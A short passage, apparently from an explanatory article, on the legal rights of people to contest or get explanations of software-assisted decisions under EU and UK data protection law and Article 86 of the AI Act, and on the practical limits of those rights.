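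In European and British data protection law, however, the right to contest a decision applies only if humans were not sufficiently involved in it, so the driver may first have to prove that Farrell's review was a sham. Legislators could remove this obstacle by extending the right to any significant decision in which software played a part. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of the AI Act will similarly let people affected by many such decisions ask for an explanation of the system's role, even if a person made the final decision.

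Rights to contest a decision still leave much of the work of challenging it to people who may have little time, money or confidence. Winning also achieves nothing if the organisation can then make the same decision again, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case say their insurer did. A driver who was never told that software had flagged him would not know what to ask for.
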